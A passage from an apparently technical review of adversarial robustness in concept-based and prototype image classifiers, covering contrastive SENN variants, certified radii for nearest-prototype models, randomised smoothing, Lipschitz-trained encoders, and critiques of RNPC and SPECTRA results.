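RCL needs concept labels, which SENN doesn't have. Several later versions of SENN instead use contrastive learning, which applies a loss directly to h to train the network to give similar outputs for related images and different outputs for unrelated ones.

*C-SENN*, by Sawada and Nakamura, uses two such losses on images from car cameras. The first pulls together the concept scores of scenes that call for the same driving action, such as stopping or turning left. The second compares each image with a copy in which white noise replaces everything except detected objects, such as cars and traffic lights. It trains each concept to respond the same way to both images and discourages different concepts from duplicating each other.

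With 21 concepts and no concept labels, C-SENN had an average F1 score of 0.618 for recognising driving actions (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). An earlier SENN variant reached 0.539, and a CBM trained on human concept labels reached 0.610. C-SENN's concepts correlated little with the human ones. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that the learned concepts could therefore reveal something new, but the low correlation also makes them harder to name.

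The noise in the masked copies is random and mostly falls on the background, so it can't replace an adversarial attack. The experiments cover accuracy and which part of the image each concept responds to, but they don't include an attack, so C-SENN's adversarial robustness is unknown.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, wanted concepts that stay the same across different kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art of the same objects. Their training adds three terms to a SENN-like network:

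- A contrastive loss brings together the concept scores of altered copies of one image and separates them from those of other images.
- A grounding loss pulls the scores of each class towards a shared average, which the training updates from both kinds of image.
- A fidelity regulariser rewards similar scores for images of the same class.

They measure fidelity as the overlap between the concept sets of two images of the same class, again using the Jaccard formula. On two collections of everyday objects, SENN scored between 0.21 and 0.31, and the new network scored between 0.47 and 0.71. The concepts also transferred somewhat better. A network trained mainly on artistic images classified 58.7% of clip art correctly, compared with 52.5% for SENN.

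Sinha and Zhang had both worked on the three concept attacks, but the main experiments with this network test only transfer and fidelity. High fidelity doesn't imply robustness, because fidelity compares natural images with each other, and an attacker can look for unnatural ones.

Robustness can also come at the expense of the explanation. In the reported experiments, the number of concepts equals the number of classes, so a network could get a perfect fidelity score by using one concept for each class. The only active concept for an alarm clock would then be "alarm clock". Such a concept would be fairly hard to attack without also changing the label, but it would add no information beyond the label. The example images suggest that the network did better, since one concept responds to the round faces of both alarm clocks and rotary telephones. A robustness test for this kind of encoder would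 have to measure both how much information the concepts add to the label and how far an attacker can move them.

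## Mathematical guarantees for prototypes and concepts

Attack experiments can prove an explanation fragile but not robust. RCL cut the success rate of the erasure attack on knees to 1%, but a stronger attack might have erased far more. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that stronger attacks have often exposed weaknesses in defences of the predicted label. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks, against 49 published defences, all but one were less robust than first reported, and eight lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. Khan and colleagues also admit that, in preliminary tests, they mistakenly included the penalty that works against attacks in the loss their attack maximised, which made their network look much more robust than it was.

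A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof about every perturbation within a radius, including those that no attack has found. But it covers only the output specified in the proof, and the radius may be too small to be useful.

### A proof from the triangle inequality

The simplest certificates are for nearest-prototype classifiers. These store a few images of each class as prototypes and give an input the label of the closest one. In their basic form, they compare raw pixels without an encoder.

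Suppose an image lies at distance 2.0 from the nearest prototype of the right class and 3.0 from the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker moves the image by a distance r. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any prototype can change by at most r:

distance to the right prototype ≤ 2.0 + r

distance to every wrong prototype ≥ 3.0 − r

The right prototype stays closest as long as 2.0 + r < 3.0 − r, so the label cannot change within a radius of 0.5. In general, with d⁺ for the first distance and d⁻ for the second, the certified radius is

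R = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2

This argument holds however the attacker chooses the perturbation. Without more information, the radius can't be any larger, because the image might lie on the straight line between the two prototypes, and then moving it 0.5 towards the wrong one makes both distances 2.5.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved this for any norm and for seminorms, which may ignore some directions of change. Once the classifier has computed its distances, the certificate takes one more arithmetic operation. They also showed that a training loss that rewards a large gap between d⁻ and d⁺ directly enlarges the radius. By contrast, a related prototype model that they trained with the usual classification loss recognised 98.3% of clean digits but none under PGD with an L∞ budget of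 0.3.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, found larger radii for the ordinary Euclidean distance. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat plane, and the distance from the image to this plane has an exact formula:

(3.0² − 2.0²)/(2D)

D is the distance between the two prototypes. If the image lies on the line between them, D is 5 and the radius is 0.5, as before. If the prototypes are only 3 apart, the radius is 0.83. The triangle inequality does not use D, so it gives only the worst-case radius. Voráček and Hein also used the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some perturbations and enlarges the radius further.

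### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget. The table gives certified accuracy for three classifiers. GLVQ (generalised learning vector quantization) learns its prototypes by gradient descent. GTLVQ replaces each prototype with a flat surface of infinitely many images to allow for variation within a class. PNPC is Voráček and Hein's version, which they trained using their own larger certified radii.

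| Classifier | Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 96.3% | 79.4% |
| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| GTLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 97.1% | 44.7% |
| PNPC, Voráček and Hein | MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.7% | 20.4% |
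| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| GTLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| PNPC, Voráček and Hein | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 49.2% | 41.9% |

These results on digits are strong. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the GLVQ classifier kept 83.6% accuracy under a PGD attack, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The certificate adds a lower bound of 79.4%.

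A robust classifier can have low certified accuracy if the proof method is weak. When Voráček and Hein applied their exact method to GLVQ, the model's certified accuracy on digits at an L2 radius of 1.58 rose from 34.4% to 67.1%. Their PNPC reached 73.0%, while the best deterministic certificate for a neural network in their comparison reached 62.8%.

The method does poorly on photographs even without an attacker, because two pictures of a dog may differ in almost every pixel. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, PNPC's certificate covered 41.9% of images, while the best deterministic certificate for a neural network in Voráček and Hein's comparison covered 60.7%.

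Because the certified radius takes so little compute, it can also be used to flag possible attacks while the classifier is in use. If an input has a certified radius above ε, no attacker with a budget of ε can have made it from an image that belongs in another class. Saralajew and colleagues tried rejecting every digit with a radius below 0.3. This rule catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also rejected about 20% of clean digits.

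To handle photographs, Voráček and Hein replaced the pixel distance with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It runs both images through a fixed neural network (here AlexNet), rescales the outputs of several layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between them. The triangle inequality still holds, so the proof still works. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and the certificate covered 40.5% of test images. Under an attack limited by LPIPS distance, the classifier was 70.3% accurate, compared with 9.8% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work.

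But the certificate limits how far the image may move in LPIPS, not how much its pixels may change. The same classifier's accuracy fell to 49% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 1/255, to 2% at 4/255, and to zero at 8/255. AlexNet evidently magnifies some of these changes enough to move the image outside the certified radius, even though they are barely visible and should be small on a scale that imitates human sight.

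The prototypes also become harder to show to a user, because Voráček and Hein train them in the space of AlexNet's outputs, where most points do not correspond to any image.

### An encoder in front of the prototypes

PrototypeDL and ProtoPNet also measure distances in an encoder's latent space, so a certificate for them needs a bound on how much the encoder magnifies a perturbation. Suppose the distances of 2.0 and 3.0 are measured in that space, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant 10. A pixel perturbation of length r then moves the encoder's output by at most 10r. The label cannot change as long as 10r is less than 0.5, half the gap between the two distances, so the certified radius in pixels is 0.05.

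An L2 perturbation of 0.05 is tiny for a digit image. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it changes each pixel by 0.0018, less than half of one grey level out of 255. The L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 perturbation of up to 8.4, 168 times as large.

Khan and colleagues state this rule as a theorem. If the classifier is safe within ε of the code, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L around the image, then the whole network is safe within ε/L of the image. They fairly call it "somewhat trivial", but it shows that a small L, which suppresses small perturbations, is not enough. The encoder also has to keep the classes apart. For example, dividing every code by 10 would reduce L from 10 to 1, but it would also shrink the distances to 0.2 and 0.3, so the radius in pixels would still be 0.05.

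L is also hard to compute exactly. Khan and colleagues note that doing so is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method is fast for large networks. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid upper bound on L, but often a very loose one. If each of five layers can at most double a perturbation, the product is 32, even if no single perturbation is doubled by all five.

### Certifying the explanation as well

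All of these certificates apply to the predicted label. Whether they also protect the explanation depends on how the network uses its prototypes and what it shows the user.

A nearest-prototype classifier gives an image the class of its closest prototype, so any attack that makes a 0 prototype the closest also changes the label to 0. The classifier therefore cannot produce the contradictory explanation that Zheng and colleagues obtained, in which an image was a 2 because it resembled a 0. PrototypeDL allows this contradiction because its head adds up all 15 distances. Choosing the simpler decision rule removes one kind of concept attack without any training or proof.

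The attacker can still rearrange the rest of the list. The clean distances of that same 2 show how much the certified radius depends on what must stay fixed. The table gives radii in the latent space, calculated by treating these distances as ordinary, not squared.

| What has to stay the same | Distances that decide it | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| the closest prototype is some 2 | 0.23 and 1.10 | 0.435 |
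| the closest prototype is the same 2 | 0.23 and 0.34 | 0.055 |
| the order of all 15 prototypes | 1.48 and 1.49 | 0.005 |

The attack raised the distance to the closest 2 from 0.23 to 1.29, so it must have moved the code by at least 1.06, well beyond all three radii.

Requiring the whole order to stay fixed is probably too strict, since few users would care if the seventh and eighth prototypes swapped places. It is more useful to limit how much the distances change. By the triangle inequality, if the code moves by at most r, no distance in the list changes by more than r. With an encoder Lipschitz constant K of 10 and a pixel perturbation of length ε = 0.05, every distance stays within 0.5 of its clean value. This limit is Kε, the encoder's part of the bound (1 + L)Kε, and it is enough here because the coefficients are constant.

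For a CBM, the natural property to certify is whether each concept is present or absent. A concept counts as present when its probability is above 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score above 0. If "black wing" has a raw score of 1.5 and the Lipschitz constant of that score is 10, the concept stays present within a radius of 0.15. With the same constant, a concept with a raw score of 0.1 is guaranteed to stay present only within 0.01. The radius for a full explanation of 112 concepts is the smallest radius among them, so a single uncertain concept can reduce it to almost zero. It would be more informative to report how many concepts are guaranteed not to change at a given perturbation size.

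The label of an ordinary CBM can change even if every concept keeps its state, because the head uses the exact concept scores. A limit on how much the scores can change would cover both the concept states and the label. A certificate for the label alone does not protect the concepts, since it allows any changes in them that leave the label unchanged.

### A certificate for the coefficients only

In *Towards Automating Model Explanations with Certified Robustness Guarantees*, Huai, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to certify explanations directly. Their network, AutoRMI, learns its prototypes without concept labels. Like PrototypeDL, it has an autoencoder and uses the squared distances from the encoded input to the prototypes as its concept scores. A separate network computes the coefficients θ, which are importance scores measuring how much each prototype counts towards each class.

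One training term pulls each prototype towards at least one training image, a second pulls each training image towards some prototype, and a third pushes apart any two prototypes that are too close.

The certificate comes from interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. If the attacker can change an input by at most ε, the input's range runs from ε below its value to ε above. Each layer then turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is 0.4 at the midpoints and can deviate by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the range is −0.1 to 0.9. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, narrows this to between 0 and 0.9. The final ranges hold for every allowed perturbation, but they are often too wide because the method doesn't account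 for the inability of a single perturbation to push every unit to its worst value at once.

Huai and colleagues certify the set of the k most important concepts. The condition is

lowest possible score of any concept in the top k ≥ highest possible score of any other concept

If the condition holds, no perturbation within the budget can push a concept out of the top k, although the order within the top k may change. Training adds a penalty for each image that fails the condition.

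The paper gives this as a condition to check for each image, not as a theorem, and does not make clear whether the certificate covers changes to the image or to the latent code. It defines the importance network as taking the latent code as its input, but then writes that input as x and places the attacker's budget around x. If the ranges start at the code rather than the pixels, applying the certificate to images would require a limit on how much the encoder's output can change when the image changes.

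On either reading, the certificate covers the importance scores but not the distances to the prototypes. Huai and colleagues criticise SENN for stabilising the relevance scores without giving any guarantee for the concepts, yet their own guarantee has the same gap. An attack could make a 7 look close to the prototype of a 2 without affecting the certificate, as long as the same prototypes stayed in the top k. Huai and colleagues suggest that the method could also certify the distances, but they do not do so.

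That extension would have to deal with wide ranges. PrototypeDL's code has 40 numbers, so if interval bounds allow each of them to move by 0.1, the whole code could move by 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63. That is more than 0.435, the distance within which the closest prototype in the earlier example is guaranteed to be a 2.

Huai and colleagues attacked the network and measured how much of the top k remained, with and without the robustness penalty. They don't report the share of test images that meet the condition, so the experiments do not test the certificate either.

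| Data | Budget | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| AT&T faces | 0.5 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| AT&T faces | 1.0 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.08 |

The penalty seems to help on digits, but the gains on faces are no larger than the spread of the results. The statement in the text that a lower overlap is better must be a slip, because it would make the undefended network the better one. The attack budgets are also hard to interpret. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 1.0 would let the attacker replace any image with any other, so almost none of the top concepts should stay the same. Either the budgets are on another scale or the attack was weak. AutoRMI is therefore an early attempt to train for certified coefficients, and its experiments are not evidence that the concepts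 themselves are certified.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers, so it works with an encoder of any size. It creates many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the network on each copy. The most frequent answer becomes the output. Let p_A be the probability of that answer under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The output cannot change within the L2 radius

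R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Moving the image by r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds still largely overlap. At worst, the shift lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B), each by r/σ. The two values then meet when r/σ is half the original gap between them, just as the two distances in the prototype proof met when each had changed by half of their gap.

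The same method can certify a single concept. The network classifies the concept as present or absent in each noisy copy, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose again that σ is 0.5. If the network detects a black wing in 99% of the noisy copies of a bird image, that prediction is safe within a radius of 1.16. If it detects a curved beak in only 60% of them, the radius is 0.13. A user could see both radii next to the concepts and trust the beak prediction less.

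One set of noisy copies would serve all 112 concepts, because each run of the encoder scores every concept. The probabilities are estimated from a sample, so each certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. A simple way to be 99.9% confident in all 112 certificates together is to allow each concept 1/112 of the 0.1% chance of error, which makes the radii slightly smaller.

The vote has to be on the concepts for the certificate to protect them. If it is only on the species label, the certificate protects only that label, and an attacker can still change the concepts behind it. If the head instead receives only the voted concept states, certifying all of them also certifies the label. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), covered in a later section, applies smoothing to concept bottlenecks under geometric and semantic changes.

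Smoothing also has practical limits. Saralajew and colleagues report that a standard version of the method needs about 100,000 runs and 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, while GLVQ certified the entire test set in the same time. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, p_A can only be shown to be at least about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This probably explains why one smoothed network in Voráček and Hein's comparison, with σ = 0.5, had a certified accuracy of 81.8% on digits at a radius of 1.5 but zero at a radius of 2.

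An L2 radius of 0.64 is small for large photographs. On a 299 by 299 pixel bird photograph, the L∞ budget of 8/255 that Hoffmann and colleagues used allows an L2 perturbation of about 16. More noise would enlarge the radius, but it would also hide fine details such as the pattern on a feather, and the encoder would have to recognise its concepts without them.

### Encoders trained to a Lipschitz limit

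The second remedy that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2019 was a local Lipschitz condition on h. Researchers have since built encoders with a training penalty that encourages this condition but does not guarantee it. Günther, Höhn and Schnuck included such a penalty in their Siamese version of SENN and tested it with a concept attack. Khan and colleagues studied the idea in more detail with prototypes, but tested it only with label attacks.

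For each training image x, they create a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise. Writing z(x) for the code, the penalty is

max(0, ‖z(x) − z(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

It is zero when the encoder stretches the distance between the two images by no more than L. After this training, they freeze the encoder and add a GLVQ classifier with one prototype per class. Each prototype is an image that passes through the encoder like any other, so the user can always look at it.

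The table compares this network with one that has the same design but no Lipschitz penalty. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten easily recognised classes. The last column gives the average L2 perturbation that the C&W attack needed to change the label.

| Data | Clean accuracy, without and with the penalty | Sampled pairs over the limit | Perturbation needed, without and with the penalty |
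|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8%, 98.1% | 25% | 1.57, 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2%, 76.5% | 95% | 0.194, 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4%, 67.2% | 55% | 0.387, 0.414 |

The penalty clearly helped on digits. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.2, the network with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while every network without it fell to almost zero. On photographs, the penalty helped little or not at all against C&W attacks and somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

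Khan and colleagues make clear that these networks have no certificate. With the limit L set to 0.032, many sampled pairs exceeded it. A heavier penalty enforces the limit better but greatly reduces accuracy. With ten times the weight on Imagenette, 13% of pairs still exceeded the limit, and accuracy fell to 31%. Setting L to zero gave nearly the same training curves as 0.032, so the penalty mostly discouraged any movement of the code rather than holding it to a particular limit.

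Sampling random neighbours is also a poor way to find the worst case. If a digit encoder is steep in only one of the 784 pixel directions, random noise mostly points in other directions, so the typical stretch it produces is about 28 times smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. An attacker who follows the gradient would find the steep direction at once. The average stretch of 0.028 that Khan and colleagues measured on digits is therefore compatible with a much larger constant.

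The label attacks provide some evidence about the explanation in this case. With one prototype per class and the nearest-prototype rule, the closest prototype can't change unless the label changes. The 53% of digits that kept the right label under PGD therefore also kept the right closest prototype. But that prototype is only a picture of the predicted class, and the experiments don't measure how much the distances to the other prototypes changed.

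A proven limit would have to come from the encoder's design. Voráček and Hein's comparison includes a classifier made of orthogonal convolutions, which cannot increase the distance between two images. It recognised 98.1% of clean digits and had a certified accuracy of 61.0% at an L2 radius of 1.58. If a concept encoder used only layers of this kind, its Lipschitz constant would be at most 1, and latent distances of 2.0 and 3.0 would again give a radius of 0.5 in pixels. Training the encoder to keep different concepts that far apart would be harder, especially on photographs.

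## Defences that protect the label but not the concepts

Sinha and colleagues trained the concept encoder h to keep its scores steady, and the certificates for h serve the same purpose. Other defences are designed to keep the label correct even when an attacker corrupts some concepts. This is easier because a label contains much less information than a full explanation. But when such a defence works, the user gets a correct label next to false concepts, which is also the result of a successful concept attack.

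### Inferring the class from attributes

A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) is a CBM whose concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as the colour or shape of a traffic sign. In September 2025, Weixin Chen and Han Zhao analysed the robustness of NPCs in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* and proposed a more robust version, RNPC.

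The encoder h is an attribute recogniser, with a separate small network for each attribute. It outputs a probability for every value, for example 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. The head is a probabilistic circuit, a graph of sums and products that represents the joint distribution of the attributes and the class. It gives the probability of class y for any combination a of attribute values. An NPC averages these probabilities over all combinations:

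P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) · P(y | a)

Here K is the number of attributes. This can go wrong on MNIST-Add3, one of Chen and Zhao's datasets. Each image contains three handwritten digits side by side. The digits are the attributes, and their sum is the class. Only ten of the 1,000 possible triples occur, including 6-3-7 and 9-6-8.

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image of 6-3-7 so that the recogniser gives the first digit a 0.9 probability of being 9 and 0.1 of being 6 (the figures are invented). The triple 9-3-7 now has a weight of 0.9. There is hardly any training data for this triple, so the circuit may map it to almost any sum, and the label may change.

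RNPC uses the same trained recogniser and circuit but combines their outputs differently. It starts from the combinations that are common in the training data and counts the attributes in which two combinations of different classes differ. If the smallest such count is d, RNPC can tolerate r misread attributes, where r is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. The neighbourhood N(c) of a class c contains its common combinations V(c), plus all uncommon ones that differ from one of these in at most r attributes. The score of class y is

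score(y | x) = Σ_c [ P(a in N(c) | x) · Σ_{a in V(c)} P(y | a) ]

and dividing by the total of all scores gives probabilities. In MNIST-Add3, any two of the ten triples differ in all three digits, so d is 3 and r is 1. The misread triple 9-3-7 differs from 6-3-7 in one digit and from 9-6-8 in two, so it belongs to the neighbourhood of 6-3-7. That neighbourhood has a total probability of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and the label is still 16. Error-correcting codes repair messages with a few corrupted symbols in the same way.

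But the recogniser's output is still wrong. A user who looks at the digits behind the label of 16 finds 9, 3 and 7, which add up to 19.

### What the bounds guarantee

Chen and Zhao measure changes in the prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For an NPC, they prove that

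change in the label distribution ≤ change in the attribute distribution ≤ sum of the changes for each attribute

The first inequality holds because the circuit's probabilities P(y | a) stay fixed during the attack, and averaging fixed probabilities cannot increase the distance. They correctly conclude that adding the circuit does not reduce robustness, whereas a linear head can magnify a small change in the concepts. But if the attack moves nearly all of the recogniser's probability for even one attribute from the right value to a wrong one, the distance is about 1, and the bound no longer restricts the label.

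For RNPC, they bound the change by the largest relative change in the probability of any neighbourhood:

max over classes c of | 1 − P(a in N(c) | x + δ) / P(a in N(c) | x) |

This bound is zero if the attack only moves probability within neighbourhoods, but it can be large even when the attack changes almost nothing. If the probability of a wrong class's neighbourhood rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a total variation distance can never exceed 1.

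Another theorem compares the two networks, assuming that the recogniser satisfies differential privacy. Here, this means that no allowed perturbation changes an attribute's probability by more than a factor of e^ε (ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget). With α = e^(Kε) − 1, Chen and Zhao bound RNPC's change by α and the NPC's by α times half the number of attribute combinations. For three digits, the NPC's bound is 500 times larger. They describe the gap between the bounds as exponential and say it potentially leaves the NPC much less robust.

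The gap comes from a loose step in the proof. Under Chen and Zhao's assumption, the probability of each combination changes by at most α times that probability. The probabilities of all combinations add up to 1, so the absolute changes add up to at most α, and the NPC's total variation distance is at most α/2, half of RNPC's bound. Chen and Zhao give an example in which both of their bounds are exact, but some combinations in it go from zero probability to α, which violates differential privacy.

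In their experiment with differential privacy, ε was 0.5, so α is about 3.5 for three digits, and neither bound rules anything out.

The better argument for RNPC is that if an attacker makes the recogniser misread at most r attributes, the predicted combination stays in the right neighbourhood. Turning this into a certificate for images would require a proof of how many attributes an attacker can corrupt with a pixel perturbation of a given size, which Chen and Zhao do not attempt. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the formal verification of systems that combine a neural network with probabilistic reasoning.

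Chen and Zhao also show that a perfect bound can be useless. On MNIST-Add5, a version with five digits, they enlarged the neighbourhoods until each covered every combination. Attacks then had no effect, but accuracy was only 29.9%. Three of the ten valid combinations in this dataset add up to 26, so a network that always answered 26 would do about as well.

### Experiments on redundant attributes

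Chen and Zhao built four datasets whose classes differ in several attributes. They compared RNPC with the NPC, with an ordinary CBM, and with DCR, a CBM variant that applies learned logical rules to its concepts. All four networks were at least 98.5% accurate on clean images. The main attack used 50 steps of PGD to make the recogniser misread one chosen attribute.

| Data | Attributes | Smallest difference between classes (d) | Misreadings tolerated (r) | RNPC compared with the NPC |
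|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 3 | 1 | much more robust |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 5 | 2 | much more robust |
| CelebA-Syn, synthetic faces | 8 | 4 | 1 | about the same |
| GTSRB-Sub, traffic signs | 4 | 3 | 1 | about the same |

On MNIST-Add5 with an L∞ budget of 0.11, the NPC's accuracy fell below 40% when the attack targeted one digit, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. When the attack targeted two digits, RNPC's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. Its advantage tended to shrink when the attack targeted more digits than r, as the counting argument predicts.

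At that budget, the recogniser's accuracy on the targeted digit was close to zero, so nearly every correct label from RNPC came with a misread digit. A right label with a wrong concept is a successful concept attack by the definition used throughout this literature. Because RNPC protected the label better than the NPC did, the attacks succeeded in this sense on more than 80% of images with RNPC, but on fewer than 40% with the NPC.

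The digit datasets also suit RNPC unusually well. In both, no two valid combinations share a digit in the same position, so any single digit identifies the whole combination. Real classes are often much closer together. In the original German traffic sign data, some signs differ in only one attribute, so r is 0 and RNPC cannot tolerate any misreading. Chen and Zhao raised d to 3 by selecting and merging classes. One merged class contains eight speed limits, from 20 to 120, so its label no longer identifies the speed limit.

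They suggest that listing an attribute twice could also increase d. I doubt this would help much, because a perturbation that makes one recogniser confuse red with blue would probably do the same to a second recogniser for the same attribute.

The attacks also never targeted the label. On MNIST-Add3, an attacker could get a wrong sum by changing 6-3-7 to something like 9-6-7, which is one digit away from the valid triple 9-6-8 and so gets the label 23. Only nine of the 81 ways to misread both of the first two digits of 6-3-7 give a result one digit away from another valid triple. An attacker targeting the label would look for those nine, while an attack that only makes the digits wrong may miss them all, so RNPC's accuracy against a label-targeting attacker could be considerably lower than the reported figures.

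### When one attack corrupts several attributes

On traffic signs, RNPC did no better than the NPC, and both models' lead over the other networks shrank as the attack budget grew. Chen and Zhao found that attacking any one attribute also made the recogniser much less accurate on the others, which they call the attack propagation effect. This effect defeats RNPC on this dataset because r is only 1.

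They attribute the effect to spurious correlations. All diamond-shaped signs in the data are white, so the recogniser may use the diamond shape as evidence of white, and an attack on the shape then also corrupts the colour. This is plausible, but the position of the attributes in the image may also matter. Each digit in MNIST-Add3 has its own part of the image, while a sign's colour and shape depend on many of the same pixels.

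Their remedy is to retrain the recogniser on both clean and attacked images. Training repeatedly picks an attribute at random and generates a perturbation against it. If the perturbation weakens the signs of whiteness in an image of a diamond, the recogniser must learn to recognise the diamond without them. After this training, an attack on one attribute damaged the others much less, and both the NPC and RNPC kept more of their labels.

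Chen and Zhao describe this training only for the NPC and RNPC, so it is unclear how an adversarially trained CBM would compare. The training is also the only part of their defence that acts on h. On the dataset closest to a real application, label predictions became more robust only once concept predictions did.

### Moving the decision boundary in concept space

SPECTRA instead changes the head so that a larger change in the concepts is necessary to change the label. Aditya Sridhar proposed it in May 2026 in a single-author preprint, *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*. The network has a linear head, so the smallest concept change that flips the label has an exact formula. Let c be the concept vector, y the correct species and t another species, with weight vectors w and biases b. The boundary between the two species lies at a distance of

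[ (w_y − w_t) · c + b_y − b_t ] / ‖w_y − w_t‖

The numerator is the lead of y over t. If the lead is 2 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 4, the attacker has to move the concepts by 0.5. Let ρ be the smallest of these distances over all other species. SPECTRA adds the stability loss

−log(1 + ρ²)

to the usual concept and label losses, with a weight λₛ. Training then tries to make ρ large.

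This loss can't directly make the concept encoder h more robust. The training algorithm computes ρ from the annotated concepts c and the head's weights, not from the output of h, so the gradient of ρ with respect to the weights of h is zero. The loss affects h only indirectly, by altering the head and so changing the gradient of the label loss. Nothing in the training discourages h from changing its concept scores sharply when a few pixels change.

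Squaring the distance also removes its sign, so the loss is lower the farther a bird is from a boundary, even when the bird is on the wrong side of it.

### Norms larger than concept space

Sridhar tested SPECTRA on 15 of the 200 bird species, with 312 concepts. These are some of the settings from his sweep over λₛ:

| Weight λₛ | Relative perturbation norm | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
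| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.092 | 236 | 0.004 | 60.2% |
| 0.100 | 4,250 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.300 | 49 million | 0.000 | 54.9% |
| 1.000 | 37 million | 0.000 | 46.0% |

No setting in the table supports both of the abstract's claims for SPECTRA, that it raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that it preserves accuracy to within 2.2%. The setting with a norm of 4,250 has an accuracy of 61.6%, more than 10 percentage points below the baseline. The setting Sridhar recommends lowers accuracy by 2 points and has a norm of 14.30. The size of that drop depends on the choice of baseline, since a very small λₛ gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

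Attackability is the average of 1/ρ, and the norm is 1 divided by attackability, up to rounding. The two columns therefore give the same measurement in different forms and count as one piece of evidence.

The larger norms can't be distances between concept vectors. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so the vectors lie in a 312-dimensional cube whose diagonal is √312, or about 17.7. If any point in the cube were more than 17.7 from the nearest boundary, the whole cube would have the same label. A head that always gave the same label would be right about 7% of the time if the 15 species were equally common, but the head with a norm of 4,250 was right 61.6% of the time. Its labels must therefore depend on the concepts, and every concept vector must have a boundary within 17.7.

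The table calls the norm "relative", but the preprint doesn't define what it is relative to. The reported norms may come from a second formula in the attack algorithm, which requires the new species to lead all the others by exactly the same small margin. When the head's weight vectors are nearly dependent, meeting this requirement can take an enormous change, even if a tiny one would flip the label. If the norms do come from this formula, training may have inflated them without moving the boundaries very far.

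The recommended setting is also hard to interpret. A distance of 14.3 fits inside the cube, but flipping n concepts between 0 and 1 moves the vector by √n, so an attacker would have to flip about 204 of the 312 concepts. Two bird species probably differ in fewer. If the head correctly classifies an annotated bird of each species, the boundary can't be farther from a bird than the nearest bird of another species is. So either the typical distance is much smaller than 14.3, or the head misclassifies many of the annotated concept vectors.

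### From concepts back to pixels

An attacker changes pixels, so distance in concept space matters only if it makes pixel attacks harder. Sridhar starts from the rule behind the certificates for latent prototypes: if the concept extractor h has Lipschitz constant L, a concept change of length ρ requires a pixel perturbation of at least ρ/L.

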